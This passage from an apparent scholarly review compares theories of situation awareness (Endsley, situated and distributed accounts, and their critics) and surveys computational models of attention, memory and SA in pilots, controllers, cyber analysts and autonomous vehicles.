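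## Later theories, and whether memory is part of situation awareness

Suppose a supervisor asks an air traffic controller how high a certain flight is. The controller doesn't remember, but knows that the label beside the aircraft's symbol gives the altitude and could read it in about a second. SAGAT would score this controller as wrong, while SPAM would score them as right but a little slow. The two methods reflect a disagreement about where a person's knowledge of a situation has to be. Endsley requires it to be in the person's mind. Several later theorists also count knowledge that the person can quickly access, and some count knowledge held by colleagues or stored in instruments.

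### Capacity and contents

Endsley seems to treat memory both as an influence on SA and as the place where SA exists. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* presents working memory as one of the critical factors that limit how people acquire and interpret information. On this view, memory affects SA from outside, much as stress does. Yet Endsley also equates SA with the situation model, which a person can keep only in memory.

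The contradiction mostly disappears if one separates the capacity of working memory from its contents. Capacity is a condition for SA, while the contents, such as the belief that a flight is at 34,000 feet, can be part of SA. A controller with an excellent memory who isn't paying attention to the traffic has the capacity without the awareness. The distinction also explains why researchers can sensibly ask whether memory span tests predict SA. If SA were the same thing as working memory capacity, the two would correlate almost perfectly apart from measurement error, and they don't.

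Endsley lists the idea that SA is contained entirely in working memory as one of seven fallacies about the model. Experts can also keep parts of the situation model in long-term memory. A pilot who checked the weather at the alternate airport ten minutes ago, and has not thought about it since, can still have it as part of their SA. But Endsley doesn't count information outside the person, so a fact on a screen isn't part of the pilot's SA until they read it.

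Wickens connects the choice between working memory and long-term memory to the "bandwidth of change", an engineer's term for how fast something varies. For example, if a flight will cruise at 34,000 feet for the next forty minutes, the controller can learn its altitude once and rely on long-term memory. If another flight is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, an altitude the controller read 30 seconds ago is already wrong by 1,000 feet, which is the usual vertical separation. The controller has to keep updating that altitude in working memory or look at the label again.

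### Knowledge within reach

In 1991, Nadine Sarter and David Woods defined SA as having access to a comprehensive and coherent representation of the situation, which the person keeps up to date by repeatedly assessing the situation. Nobody can think about a whole flight at once, so SA depends on whether the relevant part comes to mind when it is needed. For example, a pilot who programmed a descent twenty minutes ago can stop thinking about it, provided they remember it when the aircraft starts to descend.

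Under this definition, whether the controller has SA of the forgotten altitude depends on what "access" means. The controller lacks it if access means retrieval from memory, but has it if access means getting the figure in time by any route. The definition also requires the representation to be coherent, which favours the stricter interpretation, retrieval from memory, because a number on a screen isn't connected to anything else the controller knows until the controller reads it.

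Sarter and Woods later doubted that one concept could cover so much. In 1995 they described SA as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities" and turned to particular failures, such as crews losing track of which mode an autopilot was in.

Marilyn Adams, Yvette Tenney and Richard Pew treated access to knowledge as a matter of degree. They built on Adams's earlier work, *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, which makes a pilot's ability to interpret information depend on calling up both local and long-term knowledge. In 1995 they adapted Sanford and Garrod's theory of reading. Someone reading about a couple ordering dinner has the couple in focus. The waiter and the menu are easy to access, even if the text has not mentioned them, because they belong to the same scene. Events from three chapters ago are harder to access, and so is the reader's general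 knowledge of a subject like French history.

A controller's knowledge would have the same layers. While the controller talks to one pilot, that flight is in focus. The aircraft it might conflict with is easy to recall because the two belong to the same problem. A flight that left the sector an hour ago is in the episodic record and takes more effort to recall. On this account, memory is part of awareness, but how much a memory contributes depends on how quickly the controller can use it.

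Adams and colleagues combined these layers with the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle. A person's schema directs where they look, what they find changes the schema, and the changed schema directs the next look. Suppose the controller wonders whether a climbing aircraft will stay clear of the flight above it, and so checks the upper flight's label. The label shows 34,000 feet, so the controller now knows that the climb has to stop at 33,000. Not knowing the altitude beforehand would be a fault in awareness only if the cycle failed to direct the controller to the label in time.

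### Awareness as an activity

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock extended the cycle and defined SA as "adaptive, externally directed consciousness". They wanted to end the argument over whether SA is a product or a process. In their description, quoted by Stanton and colleagues (Hancock among them), information from the environment changes what a person knows, this knowledge directs the person's actions, and those actions sample the environment and may alter it.

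In the last step, controllers partly create the traffic situation they have to be aware of, which distinguishes their account from one in which an observer builds up a picture of a situation that exists anyway. For example, a controller who tells a flight to stay at 34,000 feet no longer needs to keep checking its altitude, and one who sends two streams of aircraft along separate routes makes the whole sector easier to understand.

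Smith and Hancock judge SA by whether a person keeps producing the knowledge and actions that the task demands. In air traffic control, those demands come largely from the separation rules. The controller who forgets the altitude but always reads it when it matters meets this standard, while a colleague who can recite every altitude in the sector but does nothing as two aircraft converge fails to meet it.

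Their position on memory is less clear. According to Stanton and colleagues, they regarded SA as a subset of working memory but also held that it exists neither wholly in the person nor wholly in the world. These claims seem to conflict, because a subset of working memory would be wholly in the person. Perhaps the best reading is that working memory holds whatever the person is conscious of at a given moment, while "situation awareness" refers to the continuing fit between those contents and the world.

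Including adaptive behaviour in the definition of SA also has a drawback, because a controller's good SA can then no longer explain their good decisions. Endsley's model allows that explanation because it separates awareness from performance.

### Looking it up instead of remembering it

Dan Chiappe, Thomas Strybel and Kim-Phuong Vu, of California State University, Long Beach (CSULB), argue that operators keep very little information in memory. CSULB's *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)* presents their account as an addition to Endsley's model. In their account, operators store a general scheme of what is around them and where, and use displays and other external aids to avoid the effort of mental storage.

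One motivation is research on change blindness, in which people miss quite large changes in a scene unless they are attending to the thing that changed. This would be strange if people carried a detailed copy of the scene in memory. Another motivation comes from experiments in which people remembered facts less well when they expected to find them on a computer later.

Chiappe and colleagues predict that air traffic controllers remember the general pattern of the traffic and anything they must act on soon, such as two aircraft already in conflict, and rely on the display for call signs and for conflicts five or more minutes away. A controller who has forgotten an altitude but can find it is therefore doing the job properly. Memorizing it would have used working memory needed to project future traffic.

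This fits Jaworski's study, in which retired controllers relied on their flight strips for call signs instead of remembering them. It also fits the water-plant experiment, in which hiding the display mainly impaired perception.

But a person can look something up only after realizing that they need it, and that takes knowledge they already have. Suppose a controller wants to know which of the 12 aircraft in a sector share an altitude. A controller who remembered each altitude would need 12 readings. One who could hold only one altitude at a time would have to read it, compare it with each of the others not yet checked, and then start again with the next aircraft. That would take 77 readings, 11 to start the rounds and 66 to compare every pair. At a second each, the readings would take more than a minute, and some of the altitudes would have changed by the end.

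Chiappe and colleagues would reply that controllers remember rough height bands and so can dismiss most pairs of aircraft without looking. That is probably right, but then their account also requires some memory of the particular situation. They disagree with Endsley about how much of it there is.

The Long Beach researchers tested this with seventeen student controllers, who each worked through four 40-minute simulated scenarios with their radar display in view. Questions appeared on a second screen, set at 45 degrees to the first, while a web camera photographed the student's eyes ten times a second. Some questions were about one aircraft and others about the sector in general, and they concerned matters of varying urgency. If the situated account is correct, students should look back at the radar more often, and for longer, when a question is about one aircraft or a less urgent matter.

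Two people who coded the pictures agreed on the number of glances 95% of the time, though they agreed less well on exact durations. The 2015 report of this work established that the method was usable, but did not compare the types of question. The average time that students spent looking at the radar before a correct answer ranged from 2.8 to 5.8 seconds across the four types. Even the lowest average suggests that students relied heavily on looking things up, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people keep general and urgent information in their heads. However, a glance is ambiguous, because a student may look at the display to check a figure they already remember.

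### Knowledge spread over people and instruments

In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their co-workers introduced a theory of distributed situation awareness, which goes further and attributes SA to a whole system of people and equipment. They define SA as activated knowledge for a task within a system, and that knowledge may be "held by individuals, captured by devices, etc." Henrik Artman and Christer Garbis had proposed something similar in 1998. Both groups drew on the work of Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied how navigators and flight crews use tools to think.

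Hutchins's best-known example is an airliner slowing down to land. In Stanton and colleagues' version, the aircraft has to slow from 245 knots to 227, then 177, 152 and 128, and at each step the crew changes the shape of the wing by moving its flaps or slats. The correct speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so pilots can't memorize a single set. They look up the speeds in a booklet before the approach and mark each one on the airspeed dial with a small pointer, called a speed bug, so they don't have to remember the numbers.

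Stanton and colleagues ask whether pilots who can't recite the speeds have poor SA. They say these pilots would fail a probe question, citing both SAGAT and SPAM. The criticism is fair for SAGAT, which hides the dial, but a pilot answering a SPAM question could read the speed bugs. The example therefore shows a weakness in recall tests, but is much weaker evidence that SA can't belong to an individual.

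Stanton and colleagues argue that the parts of a system combine their information through exchanges they call "transactions", which can take place between people, between a person and a device, or between two devices. For example, the pilots know which flap setting belongs to each stage of the approach, and the speed bugs mark the speed for each setting, but neither piece of information is enough on its own to land the aircraft.

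Stanton and colleagues also doubt that team members need the same awareness. In Endsley's account, each member needs good SA for their own job, and the same SA as other members only where their jobs overlap. Stanton's group replies that even in the overlap people understand things differently, because they have different roles and experience. When a controller gives a flight a new altitude, the pilot who is flying thinks about levelling off, while the pilot who is monitoring thinks about the radio reply and whether the autopilot has the right setting. Their knowledge has to be compatible, but identical knowledge might even get in the way. Endsley could describe this case as shared SA at Level 1 with differences at Levels 2 and 3, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

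### Remembering who remembers

The distributed theory draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on transactive memory in the 1980s. Wegner observed that couples and close groups divide up what they remember. One partner might remember birthdays while the other remembers when the car needs a service. Each person also remembers which subjects the others look after, and uses this as a kind of directory to know whom to ask.

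Salmon and Stanton's group extended transactive memory from people to objects. A controller who asks a colleague for a forgotten altitude is using transactive memory, and in their view so is one who reads it off a label. Both controllers remember where to find the altitude but not the altitude itself.

The comparison explains a kind of failure that is hard to see if one studies each person separately. Two controllers may each believe that the other is keeping track of a flight, so each has a directory entry that points to the other and nobody has the information. Something similar can happen at a handover, as with the DC-10 and the L-1011.

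The theory is less convincing as an account of displays. A colleague who remembers the altitude may also notice that it matters and speak up, whereas a plain label will go on showing 34,000 feet even when the aircraft is about to collide with another. Equipment that compares the altitudes of two aircraft and sounds an alarm is more like the colleague, since it alerts the controller without being checked. A theory that treats every device as an "agent" needs to distinguish these cases, because a controller can safely forget far more with an alarm than with a label.

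Stanton and colleagues apply their theory to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not understand why and put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. Stanton and colleagues attribute the loss of SA to the system, whereas many people would attribute it to the pilots. They say the loss began when the frozen tubes sent false speeds to the cockpit, which was an exchange between two pieces of equipment.

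This directs attention to the design of the sensors and the messages the crew received. But to explain why the pilot raised the nose, Stanton and colleagues suggest that noise and buffeting activated a schema for flying too fast. This explanation relies on one person's long-term memory, and Endsley could have given it. Stanton and colleagues accept that their approach sometimes has to return to the individual.

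Researchers study distributed SA by using communication logs, transcripts and interviews to draw networks of who or what had which information and when. They don't need to stop the work or guess what is in anyone's mind. But a log can show that a controller received an altitude without showing that the controller understood it.

### Endsley's replies

Endsley answered the situated and distributed theories in 2015, objecting to the distributed theory that "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." In Endsley's view, displays and documents are sources of SA, and Salmon and colleagues had confused these sources with SA itself. Endsley also considered the reminders that operators leave in their surroundings to be useful methods of work, but not SA.

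Endsley also had a practical worry that if SA can be a property of the system, designers may conclude that a design is adequate as long as the information is somewhere in the system. An altitude on a label that nobody reads would then count as awareness, although it would not prevent a collision.

Defenders of distributed SA consider this a misreading. They hold that information must reach the right person or device at the right time, so they too would count the unread label as a failure.

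| Case | Endsley | Situated SA | Distributed SA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The controller remembers the altitude | Has SA of it | Has SA of it | The controller holds this part of the system's SA |
| The controller forgets it but reads it in time | Gains SA of it on reading the label | Had SA of it all along | The transaction succeeds |
| The label shows it, but the controller never looks | Lacks SA of it | Lacks SA of it, because looking was part of having it | The system has lost SA |
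| No person or device has the altitude | Lacks SA of it | Lacks SA of it | The system lacks SA |

All three would agree on what happened in each case and whether it was dangerous. In the second row they disagree about when to start using the word "awareness", and in the third about whether to apply it to the controller or to the system. No experiment could settle either disagreement, because the two sides, given a complete record of what the controller knew, looked at and did, would still describe it differently.

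Ordinary usage favours Endsley here. Most people would say that the controller could find out the altitude, not that the controller or the radar was aware of it. A word for what a person knows without looking is also useful, since displays fail and emergencies leave little time to read them. But a designer deciding what to put on a screen may learn more from asking how quickly a controller can get each fact.

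### Whom the words blame

How people describe an accident can still have consequences. In 2007 a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, in Victoria, Australia, killing 11 people on the train. The driver had used the crossing about once a week for seven years without meeting a train, and did not perceive that the warning lights were flashing. An investigator could stop there and call the crash a loss of SA.

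Salmon and his co-workers then examined the rest of the system. People had not passed on reports of earlier near misses at the crossing, the risk assessment method had not raised enough concern for the railway to install barriers soon, and features of the site hid the approaching train. These findings are valuable whether or not one says that the system lost awareness. Endsley's model also includes expectations and poor design, so an investigator who uses it need not stop at the driver, though the distributed theory makes it harder to stop there.

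Sidney Dekker and Roel van Winsen see an ethical problem in this. They argue that once researchers had made "maintaining SA" a mark of good work, lawyers could turn it into a duty and prosecute people for neglecting it. They cite the 2013 conviction of a ship's officer in Canada. The concern is reasonable, but courts punished inattention long before 1988. In the Kerang case, prosecutors accused the driver of failing to keep a proper lookout, a charge that does not come from Endsley's work, and the jury acquitted.

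### The charge of circularity

John Flach, an American psychologist, warned in 1995 that people were using SA in circular explanations of errors, where the only evidence that someone had lost SA was the error that the loss supposedly caused. Dekker has described the same circular reasoning in explanations that blame "complacency". Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel went further and called SA a folk concept that renames a problem instead of explaining it and that no evidence could prove wrong.

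Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that SA is distinct from performance, workload, attention and memory, citing many experiments that had measured it through behaviour, physiology and ratings. They also compared a person's beliefs with a "ground truth" that an experimenter can know before anything goes wrong, such as the actual positions of the aircraft.

Parasuraman and colleagues are right on the main point, because SAGAT and SPAM score what a controller knows without reference to how the task turns out. Bakdash's review also found that SA and performance were only weakly correlated on average. This is evidence against circularity, because the two would have matched almost perfectly if researchers had merely been inferring SA from performance. But the weak correlation is less favorable by another of Parasuraman and colleagues' standards, that a theory should successfully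 predict performance.

The objection still applies in accident investigation, where nobody tested the operator beforehand. An investigator can avoid circular reasoning only with separate evidence of what the operator believed, such as a remark on the cockpit voice recorder or an autopilot setting that makes sense only if the pilot thought the aircraft was higher than it was.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton maintain that attributing SA to the system avoids the circularity. On their account, the system lost SA because SA is an emergent property of such systems, and we know it is emergent because we cannot reduce it to individual cognition. But this doesn't explain the error, since SA would be just as emergent on a day when nothing went wrong. The broken exchanges that the researchers found at Kerang do explain the crash, even without the word "emergent".

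Dekker and van Winsen also object that accumulating findings about SA can't show that the concept is a good one, because researchers collected the findings with methods that assume it. They are right that scores alone aren't enough, since one could write a questionnaire about almost anything and collect scores. Better evidence that SA is more than a new name for memory and attention is a measure of it that predicts performance after accounting for those abilities. In Durso and colleagues' study of air traffic control selection, SPAM did this and a recall measure didn't.

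### Mind and world

Flach and Dekker have also criticized the philosophy behind the three-level model. *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), Flach's contribution to that year's debate, contrasts two views of how signs carry meaning. The dyadic view focuses on the structures of the mind and leads people to treat mind and matter as separate systems. The triadic view also considers what the sign is for, and treats the mind as a means of adapting to the demands of a situation. A researcher who takes the dyadic view would ask whether the controller's idea of the altitude matches the actual altitude, while one who takes the triadic view would also ask whether the label helps the controller keep the aircraft apart.

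Dekker and van Winsen trace the idea of awareness as a mirror of the world to Descartes in the seventeenth century. They criticize Endsley's diagram for reducing the environment to a box with an arrow leading to the operator, and would rather study the operator and the equipment as one unit.

Stanton and colleagues add that good knowledge of a situation often doesn't match it closely, because experts simplify, and their mental picture may lose detail as their understanding improves. A controller who thinks of five aircraft as one stream has a less complete picture than a beginner who has memorized five altitudes, but probably a more useful one.

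These points are good reasons to be careful when scoring SA, but they don't show that SA has no correct answers. There is a fact about whether a flight is at 34,000 feet, and about whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. The critics have a stronger case at Level 2, where the correct answer often depends on goals and judgment, though Endsley's model already treats comprehension as relative to goals. The two sides really differ in emphasis, and Flach is probably right that researchers have studied awareness more carefully than situations.

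Stanton and colleagues concluded in 2017 that no theory is best for every purpose. They recommended models of individual SA for stable tasks with accepted standards, such as a pilot's pre-flight checks, and distributed SA for large, changing systems. The 2026 meta-review of SA measures similarly treats SA as a "context-dependent meta-construct" whose meaning varies with the setting and with whether researchers study a person, a team or a system.

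In practice, researchers have not given these approaches equal attention. All 14 reviews covered by the meta-review referred to Endsley's three levels. Only one reported measuring the SA of a system, and the tools it listed were SART and proxies such as eye tracking, which were designed for individuals. Network methods don't produce a simple score and so may be missing from reviews of this kind, but researchers still have little basis for comparing distributed and individual SA numerically.

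### Observations that could separate the theories

Some of the disagreement is factual, most clearly over how much operators hold in memory. One could test this by changing a display without drawing attention to the change. Suppose a controller reads that a flight is at 34,000 feet and then turns to another part of the sector. The experimenter changes the label to 35,000 and, a minute later, asks for the altitude with the display still on.

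A controller who remembers the figure and trusts that memory will quickly answer 34,000, which is now wrong. One who relies on the display will look, take slightly longer, and answer 35,000 without noticing the change. A controller who remembers the figure and also looks will be surprised. If Chiappe and colleagues are right, correct answers without surprise should be common for specific facts of low priority, and outdated answers or surprise should be common for urgent ones. If experts routinely store details in long-term memory, surprise should be frequent for both. The experimenter would have to use a simulator and choose changes that could really have occurred.

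Removing the display instead tests whether it matters if the knowledge is in the controller's memory or on the screen. Two groups of controllers might perform equally well with working radar, one by remembering altitudes and the other by looking at the display. If the screen then failed for a minute, the first group should cope better because they would still know the altitudes, while the second group would know only where to read them.

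The crucial test of the distributed theory is whether the links in a system explain anything beyond what its members know. An experimenter could test every member of several teams, including what they know about who has which information, and then check whether a network of their exchanges improves the prediction of each team's performance. If it does, distributed SA includes something that tests of individuals miss; otherwise, it is a convenient way to describe a group of individuals and their tools. Stanton and colleagues cite laboratory work linking distributed SA to success at a task, but this correlation doesn't settle the question, because teams whose members know more probably also exchange information better.

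## Formal models of attention, forgetting and situation awareness

In Endsley's theory, people gain awareness by paying attention and lose it if they don't renew it, but the theory gives no figures for how much a glance adds or how fast the knowledge fades. Researchers must choose those figures to simulate the theory on a computer. They can then estimate how a new cockpit would affect pilots before anyone builds it, and check the estimate against real pilots afterward.

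Most modellers have not compared their predictions of SA with measurements. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen*, reviewed 15 attempts to model SA in the cockpit. Only one reported a correlation between predicted and measured values, and two more noted similar trends. Another six reported what the review calls verification, which mostly meant that experts judged the output plausible.

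### Where a pilot looks

Christopher Wickens, Jason McCarley and their co-workers built the attention and situation awareness model, or A-SA. Its first part, SEEV, predicts how people divide their looking among several sources of information. The name stands for salience (how much a source stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head must move to reach it), expectancy (how often the person expects it to change) and value (how much it matters to the task). In its simplest form, with a weight on each term,

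attention = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Here is an invented example for a pilot on final approach, with every weight set to 1:

| Source | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total | Share of looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airspeed | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 58% |
| Traffic display | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| Fuel gauge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 17% |

The traffic display matters as much as airspeed but gets less than half as much attention, partly because it takes more effort to look at. If a designer moved it next to the airspeed dial, the effort of looking at it would fall to 0 and its share of attention would rise to 5/14, or 36%.

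The second part of A-SA calculates a pilot's awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, from what they look at. Awareness of the traffic rises when the pilot takes in evidence about it and decays when they don't. In the later version that Wickens and colleagues describe, a long enough look raises awareness to its maximum, or to a lower limit if the display is poor. Awareness starts to decay as soon as the pilot looks away and is close to zero after about a minute. Looking at any other source of the same information restores it, so on a visual approach a pilot can renew their awareness of altitude from either the altimeter or the window.

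If awareness decays exponentially to 5% of its initial value in a minute, a pilot who looks at the traffic display every 10 seconds will have an average awareness of 0.79, and one who looks every 30 seconds will average 0.52.

The scanning part has the best support, because several studies have compared it with recorded eye movements. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) also collected 25 studies of how often pilots miss unexpected events, to test an extended version that predicts noticing. But this evidence covers only part of Level 1, since pilots can look at something without seeing it.

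There is less evidence for the whole model. In one application, the modellers predicted that pilots who lost track of their position on the ground at Chicago O'Hare would take wrong turns, and that advanced navigation displays would reduce these errors. Professional pilots taxiing in a simulator made fewer errors with those displays, though the comparison was only qualitative. Another application modelled awareness of wake turbulence from other aircraft. Professional pilots checked its output, but nobody compared it with measured awareness.

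The rate of decay is hard to reconcile with Endsley's finding that fighter pilots' SAGAT answers were no less accurate five or six minutes into a freeze. The decay makes more sense as a measure of how out of date the knowledge has become, since knowledge does not go out of date while the simulation is frozen. In that case, the rate should be higher for information that changes faster, so no single rate will suit everything a pilot tracks.

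### Counting what a pilot knows

NASA's Man-machine Integration Design and Analysis System (MIDAS) simulates a person at work in a detailed computer model of a cockpit. In *A Computational Model of Situational Awareness Instantiated in MIDAS*, Shively, Brickner and Silbiger (1997) added a measure of SA, which they defined as the share of the relevant "situational elements" that the simulated pilot knows.

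After interviewing Apache helicopter pilots, Shively and colleagues sorted the elements of an attack into three groups. For the co-pilot, who fires the missiles, they weighted targets and threats at 0.6, the battlefield at 0.3 and the helicopter itself at 0.1. An element counts for 0.2 if the pilot has only detected it, 0.5 if they recognize its category, 0.75 if they identify its exact type and 1 if they comprehend what it means in context.

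In one example, a co-pilot identifies one enemy tank, fails to see a second behind some terrain, and mistakes a bulldozer for an anti-aircraft gun. Perceived SA, how much the co-pilot thinks they know, leaves out the hidden tank and includes full credit for the supposed gun. The three groups contribute 0.53, 0.21 and 0.09, for a total of 0.83. Actual SA counts the hidden tank as zero, which lowers the total to 0.65, and then subtracts 0.2 for the bulldozer, leaving 0.45.

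The simulated co-pilot can act only on perceived SA. A part of the program that Shively and colleagues call the SA manager looks for important elements that the co-pilot knows poorly. It finds the terrain, which the co-pilot has merely detected, and orders a sensor scan, which happens to reveal the second tank as well. Nothing prompts a second look at the bulldozer, because as far as the co-pilot knows there is nothing left to learn about it. Real operators have the same difficulty with a false picture. (The paper puts actual SA after the scan at 0.80, but it subtracts only 0.1 for the bulldozer this time. By its own formula the answer is 0.70.)

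In *Modeling Pilot Situation Awareness*, Hooey, Gore and colleagues (2010) simplified the scoring and added forgetting. For each task, such as keeping clear of other traffic, elements that the pilot requires have a weight of 2 and desirable elements have a weight of 1. An element scores 1 if the pilot has comprehended it, 0.5 if they have detected it and 0 otherwise. SA is the weighted total divided by the highest possible total.

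A pilot might require another aircraft's altitude and position, and also want its predicted track. A pilot who has comprehended the altitude, detected the position and missed the track scores (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) / 5, or 0.6. If five seconds pass without another look, the altitude drops from comprehended to detected and the score falls to 0.4. After 300 seconds, the altitude drops to undetected. That is about five times as long as knowledge lasts in A-SA. Some of the same researchers worked on both models, so the modellers had evidently not settled on a rate of forgetting.

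Hooey and colleagues used the model to simulate a two-pilot crew approaching Dallas/Fort Worth with either current displays or more advanced ones. With the advanced displays, the captain had better awareness for flying the aircraft, and the first officer had better awareness for navigating and avoiding hazards. The researchers expected this, but they had given the two pilots different displays and priorities, so the run mainly shows that the program responds to its settings.

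Wickens and colleagues describe two small studies, published by Burdick and Shively in 2000, that tested the older version of the model with pilots. In the first, ten pilots flew pairs of simulated flights that differed only in how much information was available, and the model correctly predicted which flight of a pair would produce better SA. In the second, with six pilots, SAGAT and SART scores followed the predicted order across three levels of information. Burdick and Shively called the results preliminary. The studies were also a lenient test, since almost any model that counts the available information would put the flights in the same order.

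A bigger gap is that the 2010 version of MIDAS treats a pilot as comprehending an element once the pilot has looked at it for long enough. Hooey and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the first of Endsley's levels. A novice controller who can recite the figures for two converging aircraft without seeing the conflict would get a perfect score. The controller has missed a relation between the elements, which the measure does not include unless the analyst lists "these two will collide" as a separate element.

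### How likely a person is to remember

MIDAS drops a fact by one step when a fixed time runs out, however often the pilot has used it. A widely used computer model of human thinking called ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and others, treats memory more realistically. Each item in memory has a base-level activation, *B*, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

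*B* = ln(Σ *t*^−*d*).

Here *t* is the time since each use and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. The sum covers every past use, so each repetition raises the activation, and a recent one raises it more. The chance of recalling the item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*B* − threshold)/*s*)),

where the threshold is the activation at which recall is an even bet, and *s* is the amount of random noise.

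Suppose a controller heard an aircraft's altitude 10 seconds ago and again 2 seconds ago. With *d* = 0.5, the two uses contribute 0.316 and 0.707, so *B* is ln(1.023), or about 0.02. If the threshold is −1 and *s* is 0.4, the chance of recall is about 93%. A minute later, the two uses are 70 and 62 seconds old, so *B* has fallen to about −1.40 and the chance of recall to about 27%. If the controller had also glanced at the label 50 seconds into that minute, the chance at the end of it would be about 74%.

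These parameters are illustrative. A different threshold could give the same controller almost perfect recall or almost none, so a modeller has to fit the values to human data before interpreting the percentages. The usual decay rate also does not account for long-term working memory, which would let an expert store an altitude securely at first hearing. The formula predicts only whether the controller can recall the altitude, which may be out of date by then.

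Wickens and colleagues describe two uses of ACT-R to model pilots. Keller, Lebiere and Shay modelled a pilot's knowledge of nearby storms as items whose activation decayed over time and recovered with rehearsal. Other researchers had measured pilots' awareness with the same weather display, but their data were not available in time to test the model. Boehm-Davis and colleagues simulated a descent, and their model sometimes missed a change of autopilot mode or lost its goal after an interruption. They altered the simulated cockpit to prevent these two errors, and airline pilots who then flew the same descent seemed to make fewer of them.

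### Recognizing a cyber attack

Instance-based learning theory, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and two colleagues published in 2003, uses the activation formula to explain how people make decisions from experience. A person stores each experience as an "instance", which consists of a situation, a decision and how well the decision turned out. In a new situation, the person retrieves an instance that resembles it and expects a similar result.

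Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2012), in *Cyber Situation Awareness*, applied the theory to an analyst who guards a company's network. The simulated analyst sees 25 events one at a time, eight of them caused by an attacker. Each event has four attributes: the machine it happened on, the directory, whether the intrusion alarm went off, and whether the operation succeeded. The program retrieves the instance with the highest activation, which here is *B* minus a penalty for each mismatched attribute, plus random noise. It measures time in events rather than seconds. It has no recall threshold, so the simulated analyst always retrieves an instance, though it may be the wrong one.

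If the retrieved instance was a threat, the analyst counts the new event as a threat. When the count reaches a set tolerance, either one or seven, the analyst declares an attack and stops. Dutt and colleagues also varied the analyst's experience, filling the memory with either 90% or 10% threats, and had the attacker strike in either the first eight events or the last eight. They ran each combination 500 times and scored accuracy as *d*′, which is zero for guessing and negative when the analyst flags harmless events more often than real threats.

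| Analyst's memory | *d*′ when threats came first | *d*′ when threats came last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% threats | 2.26 to 2.71 | −2.63 |
| 10% threats | −0.06 to 0.33 | −0.35 to −0.29 |

An analyst who remembers mostly threats tends to mistake harmless events for threats, which helps only if the attack comes immediately. When the attack came late, these analysts had seen an average of 10% of the threats by the time they stopped, so most had raised the alarm over something harmless. They still detected about 97% of attacks on another of the paper's measures, which counted any alarm as a success because every sequence contained an attack.

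The mismatch penalty is also partly arbitrary. Dutt and colleagues coded the web server as 1, the file server as 2 and a workstation as 3, and squared the differences. The model therefore penalizes confusing a web server with a workstation four times as heavily as ignoring whether the alarm went off, and no evidence about analysts supports that ratio.

Nobody had compared the model with human analysts, who are in short supply, which was one reason for simulating them. Dutt and colleagues say its predictions still need testing against human data. Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez had said the same of an earlier version, published under the same main title. In that version, the simulated analyst also had a 30% chance at each event of putting off a decision through inattention.

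In both versions, comprehending an event means labeling it as a threat or not. A real analyst who understood this attack would also know that the attacker takes over the web server to reach the file server behind it, then plants a malicious program there and waits for an employee to run it. The simulated analyst only keeps a tally, which doesn't record how the steps are connected.

### Programs that comprehend

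*A Novel Approach to Intrusion Detection Using a Cognitively-Inspired Algorithm*, by Thomson, Cranford and colleagues, uses instance-based learning to detect intrusions directly. The program can be useful without working as a person does, because only its accuracy matters for this purpose.

In 1997, Endsley, English and Sundararajan built a program from pilots' recorded situation models, meaning what the pilots believed was going on, and it matched the accuracy of experts. This is some evidence that a situation model contains most of what an expert needs for a good decision, as Endsley's theory implies. It is weaker evidence about how people form a situation model, because the pilots had already done the perceiving and comprehending. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the program and the pilots reasoned alike, since they might have made quite different mistakes.

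SAMPLE, a model of fighter pilots in air combat, goes further towards comprehension by calculating what a set of cues probably means. In an invented example, one unknown aircraft in ten is hostile, so the odds that a given one is hostile are 1 to 9. Hostile aircraft are four times as likely as others to turn towards the pilot, so if this one does, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. They are also three times as likely to ignore a radio call, so if this one does that too, the odds become 12 to 9, or 57%, assuming the two cues are independent. SAMPLE chains many such steps in a Bayesian network.

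This model does combine separate facts into a meaning. But experts have to supply the possible meanings and most of the probabilities, so it can't recognize a situation they didn't think of. Wickens and colleagues found no study that had validated the model. A National Academies volume on modelling human behaviour had defended this kind of work, which models how people could assess a situation, as a stopgap until researchers have enough data to test whether people really do it that way.

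Projection is the least developed part of these models. Wickens and colleagues found that most models that attempted it used rules to go straight from the present situation to an action, without predicting what would happen next. A model of projection would be especially useful because people are bad at judging their own projections. When Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui tested fighter pilots on all three levels of situation awareness in 2011, the pilots were least accurate and most overconfident about the future.

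## Applying the three levels to machines and language models

Engineers who build robots, driverless cars and air traffic control software have borrowed Endsley's three levels as a list of what the machine should do, without much of the psychology behind them. They can do this because a machine with its own situation awareness only has to assess the situation correctly, by whatever method works, whereas a computer model of a pilot, such as MIDAS, is meant to overlook and forget what a real pilot would.

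### The levels as a specification

*From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (2021), a survey of mobile robots, divides a robot's software into layers for perception, comprehension and projection. The perception layer covers the robot's own speed and temperature as well as its surroundings, much as a pilot's SA includes the aircraft's altitude.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) places SA between perception and planning in the chain from a car's sensors to its brakes and steering. Suppose a car detects a cyclist and a parked van (Level 1). It should work out that the van blocks the cyclist's path (Level 2) and predict that the cyclist will swerve into the car's lane in about two seconds (Level 3). Level 3 overlaps heavily with planning, because a car chooses its path partly by predicting whether each option would end in a collision. This makes Endsley's distinction between awareness and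 decision hard to apply to a car, though it is useful for classifying human errors.

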